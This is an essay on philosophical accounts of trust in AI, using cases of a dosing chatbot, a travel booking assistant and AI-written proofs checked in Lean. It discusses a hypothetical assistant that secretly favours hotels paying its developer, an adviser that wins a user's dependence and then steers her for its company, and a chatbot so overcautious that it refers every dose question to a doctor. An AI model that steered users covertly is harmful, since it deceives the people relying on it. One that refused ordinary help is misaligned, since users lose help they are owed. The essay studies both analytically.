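# Trusting an AI system's outputs, its dispositions, its developer and its auditors

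## Trust, reliance and the four things a user may be trusting

Philosophers, psychologists and policymakers use the phrase "trust in AI" for several different attitudes. It can mean confidence in one answer from a chatbot, in the way the underlying model usually behaves, in the company that builds and updates the model, or in the outside bodies that check the company. A person can have good grounds for one of these attitudes and none for the others.

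Suppose a patient has missed her morning blood-pressure tablet. In the evening she asks a chatbot whether to take one tablet or two. The answer is one, and she takes one.

Most directly, the patient may be trusting the output, which here is the answer that she can take one tablet of this drug tonight. She may also be trusting the model's dispositions, the ways it tends to behave across situations, including ones nobody has observed. These include how it would have answered if she had left out her kidney disease, asked in Portuguese, or pressed for permission to take two tablets. Third, she may be trusting the developer's process, which is how the company trains, tests, releases, updates and monitors the model, and how it makes those decisions. Fourth, she may be trusting an auditor, an outside party that checks the developer's systems, practices or claims. She has probably never heard of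 one, but if the app carries a safety certificate that reassures her, she is depending on whoever issued it.

One of these four can easily deserve trust when another does not. A good model can still get the dose of a rare drug wrong, while a poor one may give the right dose by luck. A company with sound practices can replace the model next week. An honest and thorough auditor may have examined a version that the company has since withdrawn.

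Goldhaber's *The Levels of Trust*, a post about AI advisers, makes a similar division. It separates the object level (whether the answers are true, consistent and complete), the process level (whether a user can follow how the system reached them) and the system level (how the incentives and pressures around the adviser shape it). The system level includes the company's motives, outside political pressure and the model's own hidden tendencies. Goldhaber imagines an adviser that gives accurate help with a trip to Paris and then, once the user depends on it, urges the user to rebook to Des Moines, where the company that runs it is based. A user who checked only the answers had no warning, because every earlier answer was true. Someone deciding what to check needs to distinguish the three levels, because different people hold the evidence on each.

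### Reliance and the extra factor

Reliance is a simpler notion than trust. In a 1994 account quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, the philosopher Richard Holton held that to rely on something happening is to plan on the supposition that it will. This does not require certainty, so a patient who takes the tablet with misgivings relies on the AI system's answer as much as one who takes it without a thought. The reason for relying doesn't matter either, which is why people can rely on chairs, alarm clocks and the weather.

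Most philosophers hold that trust is reliance plus some extra factor, but they disagree about what the factor is. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argues that it is dependence on another person's good will. She distinguishes trust from reliance by the reaction that fits when things go wrong, since only someone who trusts can be betrayed. Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock, and if he had slept in one day he would have disappointed them without letting them down or betraying them. Baier also describes a local shop where somebody has poisoned food on the shelves. Customers who no longer trust the shop may have no choice but to keep buying there, but they can still rely on security guards to frighten off poisoners and on the shopkeeper's concern for profit. The patient may likewise rely on a developer without trusting it, in Baier's sense, if she thinks the company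 cares nothing for her but expects its fear of lawsuits to keep the dosing answers accurate.

Holton argues, against Baier, that relying on someone's good will is not enough for trust. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will to get the money, but he does not trust the victim.

Russell Hardin, a political scientist, instead explained trust by self-interest. In a passage from his *Trust and Trustworthiness* (2002), reproduced by InterPARES Trust, one person trusts another because the other values their relationship, wants it to continue, and so has her own reason to consider the first person's interests. He called this encapsulated interest. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the counterexample of an employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he wants them near him to daydream about. He takes most of their interests into account but violates one without their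 knowledge. If they learned why he employed them, they would not call him trustworthy. The same objection applies to companies that depend on returning customers. A company that wants the patient to renew her subscription has a reason to keep her satisfied, but satisfying her serves her health only to the extent that she can tell good advice from bad.

Katherine Hawley's account of trust does not appeal to motives. On her 2014 definition, quoted in Tallant's *Commitment in cases of trust and distrust* (2017), to trust someone to do a task is to believe that she has committed herself to it and to count on her to honour that commitment. For Hawley, commitments may be explicit or implicit, and a role can give someone a commitment she never asked for. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* retells her example of a worker who always brings too much lunch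 and lets a colleague eat the leftovers. The colleague relies on the leftovers but has no grounds to complain on a day when there are none. But if the two have come to plan their lunches together, they have developed a commitment, and the colleague can fairly complain.

Kirton's objection, in *Matters of Trust as Matters of Attachment Security*, uses the case of a navy veteran whose ship had sunk. The rescuers followed military procedure and picked up the officers first, though the officers were fairly safe in lifeboats. The enlisted men clung to a raft for six or seven more hours, and some drowned. The veteran understood the procedure but still felt betrayed by people who had kept their commitment. Kirton argues that a theory of trust has to explain this feeling, even if no betrayal took place. This is a fair objection to Hawley's account as psychology, but it weakens it less as a guide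 to whom one should trust, because the patient needs to know what she can hold a company to, and she can look up a published commitment but not good will.

The extra factor does not fit all four objects equally well. An answer has neither good will nor commitments, so people trust it in what Faulkner, in *Testimony and Trust*, calls the predictive sense. They rely on it and believe that things will turn out well, as when they trust ice to hold their weight. If it fails them, they may be disappointed but not betrayed. Trusting a human speaker involves more, because an assertion, according to Hawley's *How to be trustworthy*, is a promise to speak truthfully, which the speaker keeps or breaks in the act of asserting. On this view, a pharmacist who names a dose has promised the patient that it is truthful. Whether a chatbot can make such a promise depends on the disputed question of whether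 machines are fit objects of trust at all. Developers and auditors are organisations of people, with contracts, policies and professional duties, so trust in the full sense fits them better.

### What the trust is for

Philosophers mostly treat trust as a three-part relation in which A trusts B to do X. The patient may trust a chatbot to put the leaflet into plain words but not to set a dose for her baby. The statement "I trust this AI" doesn't specify X. Baier, who writes of trusting someone with something valuable, points out that the limits of the task also matter. A babysitter who decides to paint the nursery purple acts in an untrustworthy way, even if he means well. An assistant that answered the question about the missed tablet and then reordered the prescription unasked would overstep in the same way.

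B must also be able and willing to do X. In *(Un)trustworthiness and (In)competence* (2015), Hawley suggests that many people are untrustworthy much more often because they overcommit or are overconfident than because they are deliberately dishonest. One of her characters cannot refuse requests and so misses deadlines; another is nice but overestimates what he knows. A chatbot is more like the overconfident man, because it can state a wrong dose as fluently as a right one. Hawley also describes the opposite vice of over-caution, never volunteering information for fear of getting something wrong. A chatbot that answered every question about doses with advice to see a doctor would seldom mislead anyone but would be little help.

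Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024), in *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, turn the two requirements into a grid. All of them worked at Google or Google DeepMind, which develop such assistants themselves. In place of motivation they put alignment, meaning fit with the user's values and interests, and they ask about it separately for the assistant and for its developer. With the patient's case filled in, the grid looks like this:

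| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | It has the capabilities to do what it is supposed to do, such as getting the dose right. | It fits the user's values and interests, for instance by putting her health ahead of pleasing her. |
| Developer | It has the skill to build an assistant with those capabilities. | It has the skill, the motives and the commitments to build an assistant that serves users' interests. |

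The developer's alignment takes skill as well as good motives, since a well-meaning company can still build an assistant that serves its users badly. Manzini and colleagues describe a medical assistant further trained on a Reddit forum where non-experts discuss medical issues. Its advice may sound compelling but be unsafe. They class this as accidental misalignment because the assistant departs from what its developer intended. It could also be called incompetence, and the two columns are not sharply separated in practice.

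The grid does not distinguish a single answer from the assistant's general tendencies, and it has no row for auditors, whom Manzini and colleagues later treat as a source of evidence about the other parties. They also acknowledge that "developer" is a simplification. One company may train the model and another may build it into the product on the patient's phone, in which case she has two processes to consider.

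### Good evidence and good luck

Suppose the patient trusts the chatbot because it sounds like a doctor. Manzini and colleagues warn of a similar case, in which a user who seeks medical advice may come to expect the kind of commitment to her health that a doctor's professional duties create. If the chatbot happens to be excellent, the patient's trust is well placed, but nothing she knows supports it. Another patient may have good evidence for trusting a model, from sound test results and an honest audit, yet her trust is misplaced because the model has a flaw that nobody has found.

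The Stanford Encyclopedia calls trust justified when it is rational, for example because it rests on good evidence, and well-grounded when the trusted party is in fact trustworthy. It allows "warranted" to cover both. Manzini and colleagues accept that actual trustworthiness is what ultimately matters, but they use the evidential sense because people can judge only by their evidence. In that sense, trust is warranted when the evidence available to the person supports it, so warranted trust can still end badly.

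A user's behaviour is a poor guide to whether they trust an AI system's advice, or whether they should. The patient may take the tablet because the pharmacy has closed and she has nobody else to ask. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Psychology*, treats trustworthiness, trust and trusting behaviour as distinct.

### How evidence about one object bears on another

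An auditor's report can give the patient a reason to believe what the developer claims about its process. A careful process is a reason to expect good dispositions from the model, and good dispositions are a reason to expect the right dose tonight. Each step is uncertain, and the uncertainty accumulates. To use invented figures, there might be a 90% chance that the process is as sound as the report describes, a 90% chance that a sound process has produced a model with good dispositions, and a 90% chance that such a model gets this dose right. The chance that every step holds is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The answer may still be right if a step fails, so 73% is the minimum chance of a correct dose that the chain by itself supports.

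A patient can check a model's answer about a dose against the leaflet in the box. If the two match, she has good reason to act on the answer, whatever she thinks of the model, the company or its auditors. The check also gives her little reason to change her views of those three. One right answer is weak evidence of how the model handles other drugs, and it has no bearing on what the company will put into the next update.

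A patient can look up the dose without distrusting the answer she was given. Tallant describes a shopper who believes that an online retailer will keep its promise to deliver by Christmas, but buys from a local store because she wants to support it. She neither relies on the retailer nor distrusts it. Much the same is true of a patient who reads the leaflet because the box is already in her hand, but not of one who reads it because the answer looked odd.

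Checking reduces the need for trust. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy imagines someone who trusts another person to drive straight home but then secretly follows the car the whole way, at which point the trust seems to be gone. That is a loss between friends, but mostly a gain for the patient. Manzini and colleagues argue that published evidence can largely replace direct trust in a developer, though never completely with systems this complex and opaque. They want evidence at three levels: the design of the assistant, the developer's organisational practices, and governance by third parties. They consider a developer's own documents insufficient because commercial aims compete with users' interests, and they cite Volkswagen's emissions scandal as a case of misplaced customer trust. Checking also takes time, and the patient would have little use for the chatbot if she looked up every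 answer.

The evidence that a user, or somebody acting for her, can draw on is mainly of these kinds:

- A direct check compares an output with an independent source, such as the leaflet.
- A track record counts the successes and failures of a system or an organisation in real use.
- An evaluation is a test in which researchers give a model chosen tasks and score its behaviour.
- Interpretability is the study of a model's internal workings, which may reveal tendencies that its visible behaviour does not.
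- Company conduct is what a developer has done about its earlier promises, faults and updates.
- An audit is an outside party's examination of a developer's systems, practices or claims, and its weight depends on how much the developer let the auditor see.

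## A booking assistant that favours paying hotels

Manzini and colleagues describe a user who thinks of an AI assistant as a trusted friend that books holidays to suit her preferences. But the assistant is designed to favour airlines and hotels that pay for special access to her. They add no further detail, so suppose she asks for a quiet room in Lisbon for under €150 a night. The assistant books one for €140 at a hotel that has paid the developer, and she sleeps well. A hotel two streets away that paid nothing would have suited her slightly better.

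The traveller has no complaint about the room. Even so, a human friend who had secretly taken a commission for choosing it would have betrayed her. Philosophers disagree about whether an AI system can betray anyone, because they disagree about whether it is the kind of thing people can trust.

Manzini and colleagues take a middle position. They think the word "trust" can apply to an assistant, because its complexity and autonomy leave users uncertain about what it will do. But they hold that it cannot truly betray anyone, because it has no motives or commitments. They see this case as misplaced trust in the developer, which knows what the assistant optimises for when the traveller does not.

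### Trusting people and relying on machines

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the expert group behind the European Union's 2019 ethics guidelines for AI, called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense". Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023), in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, disagree with him, but they set out the usual argument for his view:

1. An entity is trustworthy only if it has the right motives or goodwill towards the person trusting it, or keeps moral obligations to that person.
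2. AI systems have no motives, goodwill or moral obligations.
3. So AI systems cannot be trustworthy.

Durán and Pozzi (2025), in their survey *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI*, compare versions of this argument defended by Joshua Hatherley and Mark Ryan. Hatherley distinguishes two kinds of expectation. One person relies on another when she predicts what he will do, and trusts him when she judges that he ought to do it. A booking assistant cannot owe the traveller anything, so she can only rely on it. Ryan considers an objection that defines trust as a rational bet that the other party will perform. AI systems could satisfy that definition, but Ryan replies that such a bet is only reliance, because losing it gives nobody a reason to feel betrayed.

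In *Is it possible to trust Artificial Intelligence (AI)?*, Al argues that trusting someone sends the message "I'm counting on you", which a trustworthy person treats as an extra reason to act. YouTube's algorithm does not recommend better videos to people who trust it. Al concludes that people rely on such systems rather than trust them, and should direct their trust and blame at developers and the institutions that use AI, which can respond to both. It is less obvious that a language model is unaffected by trust, because the traveller can tell the booking assistant that she is counting on it, and those words may change its answer. Al would have to add that the assistant can change its answer without treating her dependence as a reason.

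On this view, the assistant has not betrayed anyone, but the company may have. Al holds that a hospital cannot be trustworthy if its staff are indifferent to the trust people place in it, even if it delivers perfect care. The same reasoning applies to a company that sold influence over the traveller's booking, even if it happened to find her a good room. The strength of her complaint also depends on what the company led her to expect. If it advertised an assistant that chooses by her preferences, it broke a commitment. If she inferred a friendship from a chatty tone, her complaint is weaker but still has some force, because developers may build in friendly features to make a product more appealing, as Manzini and colleagues point out.

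Viehoff (2023), in *Making Trust Safe for AI?*, objects that restricting trust to agents also restricts distrust to them. If the assistant cannot be trustworthy, it cannot be untrustworthy either, and a traveller who says "I don't trust this app" is making a mistake. Ryan and Al can answer that she can still call the assistant unreliable for the task she gave it, choosing by her preferences, and can distrust the company. They also worry that applying "trust" to software may suggest that it shares the developer's responsibility. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist whom Durán and Pozzi quote, expects malicious companies to exploit this by blaming their systems' "autonomy". Freiman (2022), in *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'*, shares the concern but expects the phrase "trustworthy AI" to survive.

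A traveller who accepts this position needs different evidence about the assistant than about the company. She needs to know how often the assistant's bookings match what users asked for, what the company promised, and whether hotels pay it.

### Trust that passes through the system

Other philosophers keep the phrase "trust in AI" but give people a central place in it. According to Durán and Pozzi, Margit Sutrop argues that people can rely on an AI system, but that only human beings can have a moral duty to make it meet users' expectations. She holds that trust belongs with whoever has that duty, so "trust in AI" really means trust in the individuals and institutions that develop, deploy and use it.

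Philip Nickel gives the system itself a larger role. On his account, to trust something is to give it discretion over a matter of value, while predicting that it will perform and holding that it ought to. The traveller gives the assistant discretion over her hotel, and she can hold that it ought to choose well because that is its function. But its designers and developers have the duty to make it choose well, so she trusts them through the assistant. Manzini and colleagues say a user may also indirectly trust the people who verify, validate or evaluate a system.

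On both accounts, the company is to blame. If an outside firm had certified the assistant as impartial, that firm would also have failed the traveller.

The booking case raises a difficulty for Nickel's appeal to function, because the assistant did what its designers intended. If its function is whatever the company built it to do, favouring paying hotels is part of that function and nothing went wrong. Nickel would have to reply that the function that counts is one that serves the user's needs and goals. He also expects developers to respect shared values such as fairness. That seems right for a product the company offers to travellers as their own assistant, but less clear for one it openly sells as an advertising channel.

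Another, more general objection is that people often judge a thing separately from its maker. Nguyen writes in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* that climbers deciding whether to use an old rope ask what the rope has been through, not whether its manufacturer has goodwill. The example is less convincing when applied to a booking assistant, because a developer can alter the assistant between bookings, whereas a rope's maker no longer controls it once somebody buys it.

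Someone may also use a product while distrusting the company behind it. Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, explain this by separating several kinds of trust. The traveller might dislike the company's values but have good evidence that its app finds quiet rooms, or she might trust the regulations the company must follow. She might also have no practical alternative.

For derived trust, she needs evidence about people: who built the assistant, who tested it, and whether the testers looked at the effect of payments. She will probably never meet them. Manzini and colleagues draw on philosophers who recommend relying on outside guarantees, such as laws and certificates, when people cannot judge another party's motives, particularly if its interests may conflict with theirs. A company that earns money from both travellers and hotels may have such a conflict.

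### An institutional test

Purves, Sturm and Madock (2024), in *What to Trust When We Trust Artificial Intelligence (Extended Abstract)*, propose treating an AI system as part of the larger institution around it and judging it by a standard for institutions. A trustworthy system is competent at its assigned task and responsive to the morally important facts of the setting in which it works, and there is public evidence of both. They want to avoid requiring full moral agency, which would make talk of trustworthy AI nonsense, and also to avoid treating good performance as enough, which would reduce trustworthiness to reliability, something even a hammer could have.

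The account covers only AI systems that inform decisions about whether an individual qualifies for some benefit or harm, such as loan approval systems. Purves and colleagues argue that no other AI systems are candidates for trustworthiness. Choosing a hotel for a traveller is not a decision of this kind, so strictly the booking assistant is neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. The account would cover the assistant if it decided, for example, which travellers may book without a deposit.

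Suppose we apply the three conditions anyway. The assistant is competent, at least at finding a quiet room within the budget. It is not responsive, because a payment influenced its choice, which should have depended on the traveller's preferences. It also lacks public evidence while the payments stay secret. Publishing the payments would not make the assistant trustworthy, because they would show that it is unresponsive, but the traveller could then decide how far to rely on it.

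A traveller who has handed over her card details may find the restriction arbitrary, since she is vulnerable too. The restriction does serve one of the account's aims, which is to exclude mere tools. But an assistant that spends someone's money on her behalf is already much more than a tool, and the three conditions give a sensible result when extended to it. Under those conditions, she should look for published tests of how the assistant chooses hotels, as well as how often guests are satisfied.

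### Trusting the assistant itself

Nguyen rejects the assumption that only agents can be trusted. In one sense of the word, to trust something is to rely on it without thinking about whether it is reliable. People take this unquestioning attitude towards ropes, the ground and their own memories, and so make them working parts of their own thought and action. When such a part fails, a reaction sharper than disappointment is appropriate, such as the alienation people feel when their memory starts to fail. So people can trust objects and feel betrayed by them, even though the objects are not morally guilty.

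Nguyen gives the example of a couple who keep a shopping list in a shared online document. Whoever is in the shop buys what is on the list without asking who added it or why. This saves effort, but it lets each of them directly influence what the other buys, and it gives Google, which stores the list, the power to add or delete items.

A traveller who accepts every booking without looking at alternatives has given the assistant similar access to her decision-making. On this account, the assistant has let her down as a part of that decision-making because it was also serving somebody else, even though the room is pleasant. If she had compared three other sites before paying, she would have relied on the assistant without trusting it.

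"Betrayal" may be too strong a word here. Viehoff argues that even many failures of trust between people are not full-blown betrayals. A student who misses an online appointment with a lecturer, for example, has not betrayed him in that sense. Viehoff suggests that all the cases share an element of surprise, the sudden reversal of an expectation. This explains how the traveller feels when she learns about the payments. It does less to settle whether somebody wronged her, since a friend who secretly took a commission would wrong her even if she never found out.

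Nguyen's definition may also be too broad. Viehoff observes that the neighbours who set their day by Kant's walks would count as trusting him under this definition once they stopped checking. Durán and Pozzi raise a related problem for a similar account by Andrea Ferrario and colleagues, in which a doctor begins to trust a medical AI when she stops monitoring it. People often rely on things without monitoring them, so it is unclear why stopping should turn reliance into trust. Nguyen can reply that the unquestioning attitude is only one form of trust and trust in agents is another.

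Viehoff thinks either concept would work if everyone used it knowingly. Problems arise when people call a machine trustworthy but still expect from it what they would expect from a person. The traveller who sees her assistant as a friend makes this mistake.

Coliva (2025) gave a more radical reply in *Hinge trust*, which draws on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*. On this account, the most basic kind of trust is a stance that people take before they can form justified beliefs at all, rather than reliance with something added. They take it towards their senses, objects and surroundings as well as towards other people. If so, it is a mistake to start by looking for an extra factor that machines lack. But the paper is about what trust is, not who or what deserves it, so it leaves the traveller's practical question open. She can also investigate a booking app before she uses it, which she cannot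 do with her eyesight.

*Caveat Usor*, a paper on trust and vigilance towards AI, accepts that people can trust AI systems in Nguyen's sense but advises them never to do so blindly. Users should be ready to suspend the unquestioning attitude when they notice signs of malfunction, though they need not look for them. This advice can work when a system's errors are visible, but the traveller's room was fine, so she had no sign to notice. Nguyen warns against letting a new technology into one's thinking too quickly. For the traveller, that means asking who else can influence the assistant's choices before she stops checking them.

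Zanotti and colleagues avoid the dispute over betrayal by distinguishing trust in AI from trust between people. In both, the person trusting is vulnerable in a risky situation, and the trusted party must be reliable and meet some further condition. For AI, they take the further conditions from the EU guidelines, including respect for users' autonomy, fairness, transparency and human oversight. The assistant fails on transparency because it hides the payments, and arguably on autonomy because it steers a choice the traveller thinks is her own. It is therefore untrustworthy, whether or not anyone has betrayed her.

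Purves and colleagues complain that lists of this kind do not explain why the items on them make a system worthy of trust. Zanotti and colleagues give a partial answer when they say that people facing an opaque system in a risky situation need some assurance beyond its accuracy. That explains why the guidelines include transparency better than it explains why they include environmental wellbeing. The traveller would look for disclosure of payments, tests for bias and a way to overrule the booking.

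Only a few philosophers come close to saying that the assistant itself betrayed her. Durán and Pozzi describe an account by Peter Lewis and Stephen Marsh that links an AI system's capacity for betrayal to its purpose and the possibility of deception. An assistant with a concealed purpose seems to have this capacity. Durán and Pozzi doubt that such thin agency can support responsibility. In this case, blaming the assistant would add nothing to blaming the people who gave it that purpose.

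### A reliable process without a motive

Computational reliabilism is an account of when a person is justified in believing a computer's output. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek developed it in 2018 for computer simulations, and others have since applied it to medical AI. Its main premise is that a belief is better justified when it comes from a reliable process, meaning one that gives good results more often than not. People can have evidence that a process is reliable without seeing inside it, and that evidence justifies them in believing the output. The account doesn't address betrayal or consider anyone's motives.

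Durán and Pozzi describe three sources of such evidence, which are technical performance (such as error rates and validation tests), the use of established scientific knowledge in building the system, and open debate about its results. When BenevolentAI's system picked out the arthritis drug baricitinib as a possible treatment for COVID-19, other researchers warned that the drug might increase herpes infections in some patients, and the company's team became more cautious about recommending it for those patients.

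Whether the traveller's belief is justified depends on what she believes. Suppose that 95 of every 100 bookings meet the user's stated requirements, but only 40 are the best available match for her preferences. She is then justified in believing that her room will be quiet and within budget, but not that it is the best one for her. The payments matter to justification only because they change which hotels the process selects. If paying hotels were the best match 80 times in 100, her belief that she had the best room for her would be justified despite the secret commission. The account therefore cannot explain why a friend who took such a commission would wrong her, though it was never meant to.

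Durán and Pozzi raise a harder problem with a medical example. Suppose a diagnostic system is usually right but tells one cancer patient that he is healthy. The system still counts as reliable, but it is unclear whether his doctors should keep relying on it. Durán and Pozzi also worry that when some evidence is missing, the few pieces available may have too much influence. In the account's favour, its sources of evidence are independent of one another, and examining the system's inner workings also has problems. A program that explains another program's decision may itself be faulty, so somebody has to check the explanation too.

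The stakes are lower for a hotel, but there is also less evidence, since travel apps do not go through clinical trials or scientific debate. The traveller would need to know how often the assistant chooses well between suitable hotels, because that is the judgement she relies on.

### Changing the case

Now suppose the company is honest and takes no money from hotels. It trained its model on past bookings that over-represented large, heavily advertised chains. The model learned to favour those chains, so the traveller gets the same room as before.

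In another version, three companies share the work. One trains the language model. A second builds the travel app and advertises it as a friend who knows what its users like. A third runs the platform that supplies the app with a list of hotels, and it moves hotels up the list for a fee. The model tends to pick from the top. The positions compare as follows:

| Position | One company, paid placement | Honest company, accidental bias | Three companies |
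|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance only (Ryan, Hatherley, Al) | The company may have betrayed her. | Nobody betrayed her, though the company may have been negligent. | The app maker betrayed her if it knew of the fees. |
| Derived trust (Sutrop, Nickel) | The company betrayed her. | The company may have failed in a duty without betraying her. | Several firms share the duty. |
| Institutional account (Purves and colleagues) | Outside its scope; if extended, the assistant is not trustworthy. | No change. | No change, but the firms hold different parts of the evidence. |
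| Unquestioning attitude (Nguyen) | The assistant failed as a part of her own agency. | No change. | No change. |
| Reliability plus ethical features (Zanotti and colleagues) | Untrustworthy, mainly because of hidden payments. | Untrustworthy, because of bias. | Untrustworthy, mainly because of hidden payments. |
| Computational reliabilism | Her belief that this is the best match is unjustified. | No change. | No change. |

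If the bias is accidental, those who direct trust at people reach a different verdict. Nickel and two co-authors, whom Durán and Pozzi cite, say that a malevolent breach of trust merits betrayal, while negligence or incompetence merits anger or disappointment. The honest company might have been negligent if it never compared the model's choices with users' preferences. Developers can have a duty to test for bias without having to foresee the particular bias that turns up. Durán and Pozzi are therefore right to object to Sutrop that developers cannot always foresee what a system that learns will do, but this doesn't remove the duty to test.

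The other verdicts stay much the same because they concern how the assistant works. Zanotti and colleagues give the example of algorithms for detecting skin cancer, some of which perform significantly worse on dark skin. Such a tool needs correcting whether or not anybody intended the difference. Similarly, the company's honesty gives the traveller a reason to think better of its staff but little reason to think the assistant chooses well.

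With three companies involved (the app maker, the platform and the model maker), it becomes harder to say whom the traveller trusted. In *The trustification of AI*, Bareis places AI in a network of actors, from programmers to platform gatekeepers. The traveller may know the name of only one of them, and she can hardly have trusted a platform she has never heard of. Nguyen, who thinks of betrayal as close and personal, remarks that a laptop's owner may be furious, but not betrayed, when the staff who make it fail. The app maker is different from those staff because it invited her to see the product as a friend. It betrayed her if it knew that the platform sold places on the list, and if it didn't know, it should have asked, since it chose the platform and made her the offer. The model maker has done nothing obviously wrong.

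Nguyen adds that online services often rely on outside components that can change at any time. A traveller who checked the app carefully in March may be using a different ranking in June, with no visible change.

The division of labour also affects what a test can show. If evaluators gave the model a neutral list of hotels, it might choose well and they would find nothing wrong, because the bias appears only when the model, the app and the platform's list are used together. The app maker could look for the bias by sending the same request many times with the hotels in random order. If the bookings follow the order of the list, the hotels at the top are gaining from their position, and the platform can say which hotels paid for a high position.

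## Computer-checked proofs and trust in a single output

The traveller could check that her room was quiet and cost less than €150, but she couldn't check whether it was the best one for her. People can check some outputs much more completely. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written solutions to famous mathematical problems, along with versions for Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step. A reader can accept these results even if she distrusts the models that found them.

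### What the models proved

One of the results, VP ≠ VNP, concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. If the table has a and b in its top row and c and d below them, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For a larger table, both multiply one entry from each row, never using a column twice, and add up the products for every possible choice, but the determinant gives half of the products a minus sign. A table with 20 rows has about 2.4 quintillion such products, but the minus signs allow a shortcut that finds the determinant in a few thousand steps. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut.

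He was right, at least for methods that only add and multiply. Lance Fortnow, a complexity theorist, explains the theorem in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026). For a table with n rows, any such method needs at least 2^(c(log n)^(4/3)) operations once n is large, where c is some positive constant. This number eventually exceeds n^k, however large k is, because n^k equals 2^(k log n) and (log n)^(4/3) grows faster than any constant multiple of log n. The theorem doesn't settle the better-known question of P versus NP, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve. Anthropic and OpenAI published their proofs about four hours apart, and the proofs differ at some key steps, according to 张's *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026).

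OpenAI's model also disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which is about flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. A cube has 6 faces and 3 dimensions, and a path of at most 3 edges connects any two corners, which is 6 − 3. Warren Hirsch asked in 1957 whether the number of faces minus the number of dimensions is always enough edges. In 2010, Francisco Santos found a shape that needs about 5% more edges than that. Mathematicians then asked whether some polynomial in the two numbers is always enough. Kalai (2026), who led a public collaboration on the problem in 2010, reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News on Linear Programming* that no polynomial is.

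The evidence for this has to come from the proof, because the shapes have too many dimensions for anyone to build one and count the steps. The smallest has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to a figure an AI model gave the optimisation researcher Sophie Huiberts.

### How Lean checks a proof

A Lean proof is a chain of small steps, each of which must follow by a fixed rule from definitions, axioms or earlier results. One rule lets the author conclude B after establishing A and "if A then B". A small program called the kernel compares the two occurrences of A, accepting the step if they match and rejecting the proof if they differ, even by a minus sign.

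People and AI models rarely write out all these steps themselves. They use tactics, programs that search for a suitable series of steps. A tactic can be full of mistakes without doing any harm, because the kernel checks whatever it produces (lecture notes, *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion*).

Proofs on paper leave out a great deal that Lean requires. In Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026), Fortnow gives the example of an argument about random algorithms that needs n^k × 2^(−n) to be less than 1. This is true for large n, but if k is 2 and n is 3, the value is 9/8. A Lean proof must handle these small cases separately, though a mathematician writing for colleagues would skip them.

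### Accepting a proof from a source one distrusts

Suppose a reader thinks that Claude, Anthropic's model, is deceptive and that Anthropic would publish anything for publicity. Neither belief affects whether each line of the proof follows from the lines before it. The proof checker's kernel applies the same rules no matter who wrote the file. The reader can download the file and run the check on her own computer, or ask someone she trusts to run it.

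When Anthropic posted its proof of VP ≠ VNP, no mathematician had checked it. *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) describes a 70-page paper with about 73,000 lines of Lean. Huiberts writes that she has not looked at the Hirsch proof but believes the result because it has a Lean certificate (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*).

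Mathematicians have long believed some proofs without reading them. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding some celebrated proofs in his field and had to trust their authors and, he hopes, other readers. Lean replaces much of that trust with a check that anyone can repeat. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. It has since retracted three because of a sign error, and none of the three had a Lean version.

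In December 2026 OpenAI posted manuscripts on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a problem about the shape of four-dimensional spaces. They came with a formal proof that nobody had run, as Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture*. Until somebody runs it, the formal proof gives a reader no more reason to believe the result than the manuscripts do.

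Running a check can also take a lot of computing power. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the Xena blog, tried to check Anthropic's 13 million lines of Lean on Fermat's Last Theorem, but his computer ran out of memory. Anthropic then gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores, and the code compiled there. A reader who completely distrusted Anthropic would want to repeat the check on a machine Anthropic had not supplied.

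### What the reader still has to trust

The kernel is small, but it can contain mistakes. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers, which he had produced with AI assistance. The proof was invalid, but Lean accepted it because of a fault in the kernel. Release notes from Lean (2026) acknowledge that the fault made it possible to prove any statement, including false ones. According to an account by Lean's developers, quoted in the Tildes forum thread *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it, and the developers issued a fix within about an hour.

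The reader also has to accept the proof's axioms, the statements it assumes without proving. Ordinary Lean proofs use three standard axioms, including a form of the axiom of choice, and few mathematicians would object to them. But an author can add others, or mark an unproved step with the placeholder "sorry". A reader can find both by running a Lean command that lists everything a theorem assumes.

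Two public projects show why a reader should check which axioms a proof uses, and why that check isn't enough. Mintpath's *p-neq-np-lean* is a "machine-verified" proof that P ≠ NP, but it adds two axioms of its own, so it establishes the result only if those axioms are true. Another project presents a Lean-checked proof as showing the opposite, that P = NP. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (2026) found only standard axioms and valid proofs, but the theorems do not imply that P = NP. The reader therefore also has to check that the formal statement means what its author claims, which Lean's kernel cannot do.

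### A theorem that passes and says the wrong thing

Fermat's Last Theorem holds that no positive whole numbers x, y and z satisfy x^k + y^k = z^k when k is 3 or more. In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Buzzard gives a formal version with a mistake in it. With the letters changed, it reads:

`∀ x y z k : ℕ, k ≥ 3 → x^k + y^k ≠ z^k`

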